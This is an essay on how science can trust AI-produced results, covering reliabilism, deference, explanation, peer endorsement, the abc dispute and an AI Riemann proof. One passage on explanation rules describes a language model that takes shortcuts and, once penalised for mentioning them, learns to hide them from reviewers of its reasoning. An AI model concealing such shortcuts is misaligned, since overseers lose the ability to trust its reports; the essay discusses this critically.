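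Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that teams of AI agents that approach a problem differently would explore more possibilities and be slower to settle on a misleading answer. This addresses the right problem, but the exam studies suggest that buying models from several companies won't provide enough variety. The agents would need different data or methods, and ideally one of the checks would involve a measurement. That costs more, and the team may also be slower to agree on a right answer.

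Keeping tests secret protects them from leakage but makes them harder for outsiders to correct. Baig and colleagues share TASTE only with researchers who request it. Good labels also take a lot of time to produce. The procedure for TASTE took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each pair in the final test.

Mo wants research agents to automatically record everything they do, including failed attempts, and wants papers to name the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution. With a full record, a reviewer could see that the one success came after 19 failures. Mo accepts that this would require new infrastructure and a lot of storage, and that the logs could expose sensitive data. A person or program would also have to read the logs.

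She would then divide the checking into three levels: automatic tests for every claim, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full review of high-stakes claims. If reviewers examine 300 claims drawn at random from a batch and find no errors, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the batch are wrong. This holds whether the batch contains ten thousand claims or a million, provided the reviewers would recognise an error. But in a batch of a million, almost 10,000 claims could still be wrong, and the reviewers would not know which ones. That is acceptable for a chemist who wants ideas for her next experiment, but a doctor who has to act on one particular claim needs somebody to have checked it.

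## Whether someone must understand

A claim can pass a well-designed independent check even if nobody can say why it is true. Some philosophers think scientists may rely on such a claim. Others think something is still missing but disagree about what, partly because they mean different things by "understand".

### Three things a person might understand

A person might understand the result (why the claim is true), the system (why it gave this output and not another), or the check (why a false claim would probably have failed it).

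The Riemann proof shows that people can have one kind of understanding without another. Number theorists can outline why the hypothesis is true but can't explain most of the details. Nobody can explain how the numbers inside Claude led it to one construction rather than another. But people who have studied proof assistants can explain why Lean would probably have rejected a false proof.

Understanding how a system learned is also different from understanding what it learned. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the procedure for training a neural network is transparent, and that students in a first course often have to program it. They still can't explain how the trained network gets from its input to its output.

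### The argument from reliability

The best-known case for doing without an understanding of the system is *computational reliabilism*, which Durán and Formanek (2018) set out in *Grounds for trust*. They adapt a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, but a lucky cup from a bad machine is no guide to the next one. The argument goes roughly like this:

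1. If a process is reliable enough, people are justified in accepting its results.
2. People can show that a process is reliable without seeing how it works.
3. So people can be justified in accepting results without understanding the process behind them.

Durán and Formanek write about belief, but their argument works at least as well for acceptance. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) restates their view in terms of acceptance. Reliability gives people reasons to act on an output and use it in further thinking, and later evidence can override those reasons.

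Durán and Formanek wrote about computer simulations, which run through too many steps for anyone to follow. They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Researchers can test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its output matches measurements, compare it with models built in other ways, check how well similar methods have worked before, and ask experts.

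Durán and Formanek give the example of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that followed individuals and one that divided the population into regions. The simulations produced nearly the same timing for the peak in infections, though the regional simulation's estimate of the share of people infected was 5 to 10 per cent higher. Durán and Formanek take the agreement as a good reason to believe the timing. But both simulations had the same starting conditions, so comparing them could not have revealed a mistake in those conditions.

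A sceptic can ask what makes the checks reliable. A simulation may depend on a second program for its random numbers, for example, and if those numbers aren't random, nobody should trust the results. Durán and Formanek want researchers to have reasons for relying on each method in the chain, but admit they can't say where the chain ends. Their opponents have the same problem, because a mathematician who understands a proof relies on her memory and reasoning, and she can't check those without using them.

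### When accuracy is not enough

The first premise looks doubtful if "reliable" only means "usually right". In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They trained it on more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of people with no criminal convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted for them. Durán reports that the network sorted the faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with about 95 per cent accuracy. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

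Durán denies that this justifies anyone in believing that a particular person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had information only about faces. He therefore wants more than good technical performance: the algorithm's concepts should fit with established science, and a research community should have tested and debated the algorithm.

This makes the premise defensible, but it requires someone who knows the subject well enough to judge whether the categories make sense. Scientists can still accept results from a network whose workings nobody can explain, as long as they understand what it is meant to measure.

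Durán's requirement can also be hard for machine-made concepts to meet. Two of the four variables that a program found for the double pendulum matched nothing in physics, so they would do badly on this part of his test however well they predicted the motion. Durán says that such indicators come in degrees and that no single one is decisive, but he doesn't say how to weigh them, so it is unclear whether these variables would pass the test as a whole.

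### Where the track record runs out

The second premise is true of many systems, but only for some of their uses. Researchers can measure a system's reliability only on questions they can answer by other means, and these are often not the questions they most want it to answer.

Doboszewski and Elder describe a cosmology team that used about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes to develop models that estimate from a single galaxy how much matter its universe contains. The estimates were accurate to about 10 per cent. But models trained on universes from one simulation program failed on universes from another, and vice versa. Tests on more galaxies from the first program would never have revealed this failure, and the real universe may differ from both programs' simulations.

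Doboszewski and Elder respond with conditions that researchers can meet without examining the network's internal workings. Researchers should use training data that covers a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, track any biases they introduce, and test the method in a domain that people have already explored by other means. For new domains, Doboszewski and Elder look for agreement between independent methods. This is good advice, but it again relies on people who understand the subject, since somebody has to judge which possibilities are physically reasonable.

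A reliability figure also depends on which cases someone counts. Suppose that a diagnostic program is right about 95 per cent of patients. Nine-tenths of them have the common form of a disease, and it is right about 99 per cent of those. The other tenth have a rare form, and it is right about only 59 per cent of those:

0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 59 = 95.

A doctor could truthfully quote either 95 or 59 per cent to a patient with the rare form, and 59 is clearly more useful. But the patient may also be elderly, and perhaps nobody has counted elderly patients with the rare form. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right group the *generality problem*. The track record isn't already divided into groups, so the doctor has to choose the right one using what she knows about the disease.

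IBM's Watson for Oncology, which diagnosed cancer and recommended treatment, is an example of a system that was reliable in one place but not in others. Durán reports that it succeeded in the United States, though others say IBM exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis.

Users also need to know when to stop relying on a system. Durán says an algorithm becomes unreliable if its failures persist, but he doesn't say how many failures that takes. Suppose a model's error rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent because the cases have changed. Its users would have to check about 400 new cases to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. A weather service that starts a forecast every six hours gets that many in a little over three months, while a laboratory that measures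 ten protein structures a year would need 40 years. Someone who understood why the model worked might see on the first day that the new cases were different.

### Deferring to a system that is usually right

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks what people should do with their own judgement when an AI system is more accurate than they are. One answer, which simple arithmetic seems to support, is to replace their judgement completely with the system's.

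Suppose that a program reads 95 per cent of scans correctly and a doctor reads 80 per cent correctly. Each scan has only two possible readings, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the program is right is

(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 83 per cent.

If the doctor follows her own reading whenever it differs from the program's, she will be right 80 per cent of the time, the same as if she had no program.

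Lange still rejects complete replacement. A program's good record can lead users to assume that it has already considered everything they know. It also shows no hesitation that might warn them of a mistake. He would have people defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
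- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has evidence that the system probably did not consider

This gives users some guidance on when to stop. The last condition is hard to apply to an opaque system because the user often can't tell what information it used, though she may know what information it couldn't have used. If the program receives only the scan, it has no information about the patient's fall last week. The doctor in the example should overrule it for a reason like that, not just because she reads the same shadow differently.

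Lange thinks few current systems easily meet his standard for default deference. Some narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have been through rigorous clinical tests and doctors have a way to question odd results.

### Discovery and justification

Mizrahi thinks a good track record can't make up for opacity, and would use opaque systems only to suggest ideas. He quotes scientists who compare using AlphaFold to skipping to the last scene of a film, which shows how the story ends but not why. AlphaFold indeed doesn't explain how a protein folds. But an X-ray measurement also shows only the final shape, and it still counts as evidence, so the lack of an explanation can't be what is wrong with AlphaFold's predictions.

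Mizrahi argues more directly that if nobody can inspect how a system reached an output, nobody can test or justify that output. This confuses inspecting a process with testing its output. Crystallographers regularly test AlphaFold's predictions without inspecting the network. His rule would also be unworkable for weather forecasts, since forecasters could not accept a forecast for Friday until Friday.

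In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues more narrowly that opacity is mainly a problem when people treat a network's outputs as findings or base high-stakes decisions on them. Duede holds that opacity does no harm when the network only guides people towards a finding that they justify in another way.

His first example is the collaboration on knot theory, in which a network predicted an algebraic property of knots from their geometry with 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The mathematicians worked out which three geometric quantities mattered most and guessed a formula. They found counterexamples, revised the formula and wrote a proof of the new version that uses nothing from the network.

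The other example is predicting where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in those predictions. Geophysicists had not considered these quantities relevant, but they can now defend a theory that includes them by the usual standards of their field, whether or not the network represents the quantities.

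These cases strongly support Duede's view of discovery, but give less support to his claim that a network's findings usually need an explanation of how the network works. He says most disciplines require more than success on held-out tests. But medicines agencies have accepted drugs on trial evidence alone, and meteorologists judge their models largely by the accuracy of their past forecasts.

A philosopher can also accept that AlphaFold produces knowledge and still want science to rest on principles. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) sets out three claims that can't all be true:

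1. AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
2. Predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless they can be derived from established principles.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque.

The paper keeps the first two claims and gives up the third. On this account, a prediction can be part of scientific knowledge even if it is opaque to every scientist.

### Proofs that people can share

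Mathematics might seem to need a stricter rule. De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs are special because a reader can, in principle, check one for herself. Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted 17.5 million lines of code hasn't checked the proof for herself. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, but mathematicians can find and discuss these because they can follow the argument.

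Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), he would call even a formally verified proof "incomplete" if nobody could explain it properly. He adds that a result should not be published if its authors can't give experts a clear talk about it.

These arguments, like Tymoczko's objection to the four-colour proof, are mostly about what deserves to be called a proof, and they are convincing on that point. But a mathematician who only wants to use the Riemann hypothesis as a premise needs to know that it is true, and mathematicians already use many theorems whose proofs they have never read.

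Someone who wants to adapt a method to another problem needs an understanding that a formal check doesn't provide. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, argues that when correct proofs become easy to produce, the scarce resource is a shared understanding of why a result matters and how to extend it.

### Understanding as an aim of science

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, make the strongest case that something would be lost even if AI never made mistakes. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. Most people would use its answers, and Heidari and Mohseni think they should. But nobody could explain why a vaccine worked, or continue the work if the oracle disappeared.

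They conclude that one indispensable aim of science is human understanding, which a community shares and passes on to new researchers. No single person has to understand everything, but people in the community must be able to explain its claims, challenge them and keep the skills to do so. They give three reasons:

- understanding is valuable in itself
- people who understand can anticipate failures and correct them
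- a society can't really govern what it does if it can't contest the claims it acts on

The first reason supports paying people to explain results that already work, but it doesn't affect whether those results are safe to use. The second reason does affect safety, because people may need to repair or replace a system when it fails, and the skills for this can fade. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who used AI while learning a new programming library were later worse at understanding its concepts and finding bugs. Using AI did not save them significant time.

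Heidari and Mohseni allow people to use a result before anyone can explain it. They call a finding *verified* once accepted methods have confirmed it, and *understood* only when people can also explain, defend and contest it. Doctors can use a verified treatment while researchers study why it works, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century.

This also affects a dispute about trust. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, sees a problem for the common view that scientists who depend on work they can't follow must trust somebody accountable for it. Nobody may understand an essentially opaque network well enough to be accountable for its results. Ortmann's *Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. Heidari and Mohseni reply that established reliability may be enough for knowledge, but not for understanding. That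 seems right, so both sides can agree about whether to use a predicted structure.

The rival views ask for different kinds of understanding, partly because they are about different decisions:

| View | The result | The system | The check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Durán and Formanek, on accepting outputs | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Lange, on deferring to AI | Not needed | Enough to know its limits | Needed |
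| Mizrahi, on using a system to justify claims | Not needed if other methods confirm it | Needed | Needed |
| Duede, on treating outputs as findings | Not needed | Usually needed | Needed |
| De Toffoli and Duede, on what a proof should be | Needed | Not needed | Not enough |
| Heidari and Mohseni, on what science is for | Needed, though not before use | Not needed | Needed |

Understanding the check is the hardest of the three to do without. With some of the A-Lab's compounds, for example, only someone who knew what X-rays can't distinguish would realise that a perfect match was inconclusive.

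### How a rule requiring explanations can fail

A cautious regulator might still want an explanation with every AI result. Software such as LIME can supply one by fitting a simple model to a network's behaviour around a single case. If the network predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted in favour of flu and a lack of fatigue against it.

An explanation can satisfy people without helping them understand. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes a study in which people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although they had no basis for doing so. In another study it reviews, students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew. People also like simple, numerical explanations, which tend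 to make them feel they understand whether or not they do.

Messeri and Crockett call the result an *illusion of explanatory depth*. Scientists are prone to it too, for instance when they assume that a model that predicts well must reflect the process that generated the data. Messeri and Crockett also warn of two related illusions: that AI tools can test every hypothesis, and that they have no point of view.

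Much of this evidence comes from online volunteers and students, so the effect on experts in their own field may be smaller. But a regulator who asks reviewers whether they understand a model will mostly learn whether they feel they understand it. Asking them to predict its output in new cases would be a better test. Better writing may not improve understanding. Tao warns that AI can polish a proof until it is easy to read but hard to learn from.

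An explanation may also be false. Many tools explain a network by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. Doboszewski and Elder, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, point out that such a model shows only how the network might work. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica built a model that reproduced the scores of the sentencing software COMPAS and showed racial bias. Rudin objected that this did not establish how COMPAS itself produced its scores.

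Suppose a network detects pneumonia by reading a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on pictures of its sickest patients. An explanation based on cloudy patches in the lungs might match the network's answers on 95 per cent of that hospital's pictures. Doctors would find the explanation very convincing, but it would be useless at the next hospital. Rudin proposes building models that people can follow from the start, which she thinks can often be as accurate as opaque ones if experts put in the extra work. Where she is right, that is better than explaining an opaque model afterwards.

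A language model's written reasoning can leave out what the model did, so it may be no more trustworthy than a second model's imitation. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 100 of 1,000 tasks and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. If its developers then penalise it for every shortcut it mentions, it may learn to mention only 30 while still taking 100. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would see two-thirds fewer shortcuts and could easily conclude that the model was behaving better. A regulator who rewarded companies for reassuring explanations might encourage the same omissions.

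Finally, a strict rule that someone must understand a result would reject useful results that nobody can explain yet. It would have kept anaesthetics out of operating theatres for generations, and it would have stopped hurricane forecasters from using DeepMind's cyclone model, which predicts the positions of storms better than the physical ensemble does. The OECD avoided this problem for toxicity models by asking for a mechanism only "if possible".

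## Who must vouch, and how communities get it wrong

Even when somebody understands a result, most people who use it don't. They rely on that person's word, or on an endorsement from a journal, a prize committee or a famous colleague. Scientists depended on one another this way long before AI, and the practice has well-known weaknesses.

### What experts take on trust

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then searched more than two million pictures and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

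In such cases, Hardwig says, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe the claim. B's reasons concern A's training and honesty, not particles. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. He also thinks people who insisted on judging everything for themselves would hold cruder and less reliable beliefs.

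A chain of vouching has to end with somebody who has the evidence. For the Riemann hypothesis, it ends with volunteers and experts on Lean, who can vouch for the check but not for all of the reasoning.

An AI system is a poor candidate for the end of the chain of vouching. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) points out that most philosophical accounts require a witness to intend to communicate something, and he presumes that current AI systems have no intentions. He suggests treating them *as if* they were witnesses, to see which lessons about human experts still apply.

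The lesson about reputation applies badly to AI. The philosopher David Hull thought concern for their reputations gave scientists a strong enough reason to report honestly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) objects that this works only if someone catches those who cheat. Critics took 12 years to debunk Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim that a vaccine was linked to autism. An AI model has no career to lose. Its developer has a reputation, but can retire a discredited model and sell the next one.

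### When agreement counts as evidence

The philosopher Helen Longino asks what a community must be like for its agreement to mean anything. She starts from the fact that data support a hypothesis only given background assumptions. Suppose people with more of some hormone behave differently. This suggests the hormone causes the behaviour only if we assume that hormones control such behaviour rather than result from it. Scientists often don't notice their own assumptions, so they need other people to point them out.

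Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, sets four conditions:

- there are recognised places to criticise evidence, methods and assumptions
- the community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism
- there are public standards that critics can appeal to
- members have equal intellectual authority, so that agreement doesn't come from political or economic power or from shutting out dissenters

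She later called the last condition "tempered" equality. Every point of view deserves a hearing at first, but people can lose their standing if they don't respond to criticism.

AI developers can meet some of these conditions easily. Published Lean code meets the public standards condition better than most human proofs do, because anyone can run the same checks. Responding to criticism is harder for a model alone, since it may correct a mistake in one conversation and repeat it in the next. Its developer has to respond instead, as OpenAI did when it withdrew three papers within a day. Equality is the hardest condition to meet, because a company that owns the model, the logs and the computers can repeat or extend the work whenever it likes, while its critics need its permission.

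In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google propose trusting AI agents that are demonstrably competent, open to being proved wrong and habitually honest, with technical records of where information came from. All of this would help, but most of it concerns the agent, while Longino's conditions concern the people around it. A very reliable model would still not meet those conditions if nobody outside the company that built it could challenge the company's claims about it.

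A community can also meet all four conditions and still be wrong. Longino notes in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* that an assumption everybody shares will escape criticism, and may even seem stronger for having survived. This is a social form of correlated error. Her remedy is criticism from outside the community, which is possible only if someone outside knows enough to offer it.

### From a proof to a textbook

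Endorsement also takes time. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao divides the life of a mathematical result into five stages. Someone generates a proof, someone verifies it, and someone explains it clearly. Editors and referees then help the community accept it, which usually means publication. Finally, mathematicians work it into the standard theory, often with a better proof, and teach it to students. Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable.

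AI has sped up the early stages far more than the later ones, so Tao expects proofs to pile up between them. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that a field starts the year with no backlog, and that each stage can handle a fixed number of proofs a month:

| Stage | Proofs handled per month | Waiting to enter this stage after a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generation | 1,000 | – |
| Verification | 800 | 2,400 |
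| Exposition | 100 | 8,400 |
| Publication | 40 | 720 |
| Absorption into the standard theory | 5 | 420 |

Of the 12,000 proofs generated, 60 reach the textbooks. That number would stay the same even if better software let the field verify all 1,000 proofs a month. The backlog of 2,400 unverified proofs would disappear, but 10,800 verified proofs would be waiting for someone to explain them.

Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining, refereeing and organising results. He would let journals use AI to filter out submissions with missing references or inadequate verification, but he doesn't think AI can replace human referees. He also wants authors to say which tools they used, because the worst outcome would be mathematicians using AI in secret to avoid their colleagues' disapproval.

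### The Leiden Declaration and the Clay rules

Several of Tao's recommendations come from the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). A 16-person working group published it on 2 June, after a conference in Leiden the previous September. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

The working group holds human authors solely responsible for the correctness of their papers, whatever tools they used. It objects to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper, because the publicity comes before anyone can evaluate the work. It wants professional societies to insist on peer-reviewed publication. The societies might also require a human description of the central argument, a formal proof where appropriate, or outside review before submission.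 The group also calls for public laboratories for automated mathematics that don't depend on industry for money or management.

The Riemann proof, released without a paper, fell well short of these standards, yet outsiders checked it more thoroughly than referees check most journal articles. Peer review is therefore not the only way to establish that a theorem is true. The complaint about press releases is stronger for less famous results that nobody has checked, since a newspaper reader can't tell them from checked ones. The working group can't enforce these standards, and acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in companies' decisions.

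The Clay Mathematics Institute has more leverage because it offers a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems it announced in 2000. Under rules it revised in 2018, a solution must appear in a respected refereed publication, two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the Riemann hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of the seven. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute does not consider formal verification enough for the prize. Mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it.

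This rule is reasonable for a prize, which can be delayed with little harm and is partly meant to reward progress in understanding, but it has no bearing on whether the theorem is true.

### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

The dispute over the abc conjecture shows why general acceptance should be required even for a proof that has passed peer review.

The abc conjecture concerns two whole numbers *a* and *b* with no common factor, and their sum *c*. Let *r* be the product of all the different primes that divide any of the three. Usually *r* is larger than *c*, but for 1 + 8 = 9 the primes are 2 and 3, so *r* is only 6. According to the conjecture, for any power *k* greater than 1, *c* is bigger than *r*ᵏ in only finitely many cases.

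In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, over 500 pages in all, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They relied on inter-universal Teichmüller theory, a framework he had developed over many years, largely alone. It had so much new vocabulary that most number theorists could not get far into it. A small group, many of them with ties to Kyoto, studied it at length and said it was correct.

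Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two leading German mathematicians, went to Kyoto in March 2018 to discuss the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that it failed at one step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. The argument uses many copies of the same mathematical objects and compares measurements made in different copies. Scholze and Stix argued that matching the copies consistently makes the crucial inequality trivial, so that it implies nothing about *a*, *b* and *c*. Mochizuki replied that they had merged copies that his theory has to keep apart, and each side thought the other had made a basic mistake.

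Mochizuki's papers came out in 2021 in a journal run by his own institute. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision to publish them. After publication, most number theorists outside his circle still considered the conjecture unproved. If the conjecture had been one of Clay's problems, the papers would probably have met the rules on publication and waiting time by 2023 and failed only the rule on acceptance.

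Longino's conditions help explain what went wrong. The two sides had a place to argue and, in principle, the same standards of proof, but neither changed its mind in response to the other. This left laypeople, who here may include even professors of number theory, in a position that Hardwig thinks has no good solution. When experts disagree and laypeople can't tell which expert is better, he advises suspending judgement.

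In 2025 Mochizuki himself spoke in favour of translating the theory into Lean. Formal checking suits this dispute well because the disagreement is about whether one step follows from the steps before it. If a complete formal proof passed the checks, the critics would have to accept it, since the conjecture is short enough for them to read the formal statement themselves. A failed attempt would settle much less, because Mochizuki's supporters could say that the translators had misunderstood the theory, as they said about Scholze and Stix.

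### A study of AI in a laboratory

Experts can also agree too easily. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described how a large American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists looking for new materials. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents, and the best scientists' output nearly doubled while the weakest third gained little.

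Two of MIT's most eminent economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper in the press. Acemoglu had just won a Nobel Prize. In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew about materials research contacted them with doubts about how the tool worked and about a laboratory he had never heard of. They took the matter to MIT, which reviewed it confidentially. In May 2025 the university said it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the data, or in the research itself, and asked that the paper be withdrawn. It did not publish its detailed findings, citing student privacy.

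The paper didn't name the company, so readers could not ask it whether the laboratory existed, which tool it used or how many materials it had made. Confidential company data are common in economics. An economist could judge from the manuscript whether the methods were sensible and whether the results fitted with other research, but not whether the numbers described real scientists. Readers had to take one student's word for that, which is where their chain of trust, in Hardwig's terms, ended.

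The second endorsement also added less than it seemed to, because both professors were judging the same manuscript and the same data. The doubts came from someone outside economics who had a different idea of what a normal materials laboratory looks like. A chemist might also have asked what counted as a new material, the question that caused the A-Lab so much trouble. Longino would probably have expected the doubts to come from someone with different background assumptions.

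### When the developer vouches for its own result

Hardwig allows a layperson to disregard an expert who has a personal interest in the answer. By this standard the public has good reason to be wary of AI companies, because the same firm often builds the model, picks the problem, announces the solution, explains why it matters and sells access to the model.

He adds that bias matters less among equals, because they can test one another's arguments. A company's interest therefore matters most for claims that only the company can check. Anthropic's interest in the Riemann proof gives little reason to doubt the theorem, since outsiders have checked the code, but more reason to be cautious about how much the humans contributed. Tao lists other facts that companies often leave out, including the number of attempts, the computing cost, and whether similar solutions were already in the literature.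 Anyone judging whether a model will be useful for other work needs those facts more than the theorem.

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, describes a dispute over credit. In 2024 the student Sidharth Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska began a formal proof of Viazovska's theorem on the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions. The company Math Inc. contributed openly in November 2025, then stopped communicating. Early the next year the team learned that the company's AI system had finished the proof, building on almost two years of their planning. They worried that a triumphant press release would remove any incentive to make the code usable by others. Math Inc. agreed to share the credit and help improve the code.

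Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that the team found it easier to throw away the AI's code and start again, still with help from AI, than to improve it. Avigad and colleagues praise other company projects, such as OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, because mathematicians learned from them and built on them. The theorem was correct in both kinds of case, but only people outside the company were in a good position to say whether the work was useful.

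Independent judges are hard to find. The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions nobody has posted online. According to Tao, expert referees in its second round passed at least one system's solution to seven of the ten problems. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, objects that the funding came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose systems were being tested, and that some of it went to research grants for the referees. The directors took no pay. The funding doesn't show that any grade was wrong, but a sceptic who wanted an outside opinion would have to look elsewhere.

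### When a profession has something to lose

Mathematicians have interests too. Weinreich argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics and says openly that jobs are at stake, because universities may not see why they should pay people to type prompts. He wants departments to reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI and to give more weight in promotions to papers written without it. An outsider could therefore be as wary of mathematicians' judgment of AI proofs as of a company's.

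An interest in the outcome doesn't make an argument wrong, though, and Weinreich's argument is serious. He thinks a paper is valuable mainly as evidence that its author has come to understand a piece of mathematics. He describes an experiment by Ronnie Cheng, who finished a paper on matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independence in algebra and geometry) and, before releasing it, gave the same problem to an AI system called Danus. Without access to the paper, Danus wrote an equivalent proof. A hiring committee could fairly credit Cheng for the first proof and nobody for the second, but a mathematician who only needs the theorem can rely on either.

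Communities can reject good ideas even when nobody's job is threatened. Most doctors dropped an early theory that bacteria caused stomach ulcers and blamed acid for decades, though the bacterial theory turned out to be largely right. The philosopher Kevin Zollman has suggested that the doctors gave up on it too soon because they were too well connected to one another.

In Kevin Zollman's computer models, researchers choose between two theories using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If everybody hears from everybody, a few misleading early results can lead the whole community to abandon the better theory, and then nobody collects the data that would show it is better. If each researcher hears from only two others, the group takes longer to agree but is more often right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the effect disappears in larger groups,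 or when one theory is clearly better than the other. Still, a company announcement that reaches a whole field at once comes close to the case where everybody hears from everybody, whether the first reaction is enthusiasm or scorn.

### Proposed remedies

The Leiden working group asks authors to disclose their tools and computing resources. Tao's complaint about missing information suggests that they should also disclose failed attempts. This would help most with experiments and claims about what a model can do, where selective reporting is most misleading. If a proof has passed formal checks, the failed attempts have no bearing on whether the theorem is true. Disclosure also relies on the people whose honesty is in question, so it would have given little protection in the MIT case.

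Outside replication doesn't have this weakness, but it is rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by John Ioannidis and others showing that scientists seldom try to repeat one another's studies, and that contradicted results stay in the literature. When data are confidential, a journal could send an auditor who promises not to name the company. A single visit might have resolved the doubts about the MIT study. If a result depends on a company's private model, outsiders would also need access to the model, which the company can refuse.

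Most referees are unpaid, so paying them is an obvious response to Tao's backlog. AI companies could afford this, but First Proof shows how awkward it is to accept their money. An independent body could collect the money and choose the referees without consulting the donors. Payment would relieve a shortage of labour, but Mochizuki's referees had years to work on his papers. The main problem was that so few people outside his circle could confirm the referees' judgement.

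Weinreich proposes a different reward. Anyone who showed a complete understanding of a paper would be entitled to co-own it, even years after publication. Journals would have to examine the candidates, which would be slow. But readers would get a public list of people able to answer questions about the result, and could see if everyone on it came from the same institute.

Provisional acceptance lets people use a result before these checks are complete. For more than a century, number theorists have proved many theorems that begin "assuming the Riemann hypothesis", so everyone can see which results depend on it. A journal or database could similarly label an AI result with what remains unchecked and a date for review. The MIT study might have carried the label "company and data not independently confirmed", with a one-year deadline for confirming them.

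Someone has to decide in advance what happens if the review date passes without a review. If the result loses its status, opponents can get rid of it by declining to review it, but if it keeps its status, the developer has little reason to help the reviewers. A sensible default would depend on who caused the delay. A result could lapse if its developer had withheld data or code that reviewers asked for, and keep its status for another term if the developer had supplied everything and no reviewer had come forward.
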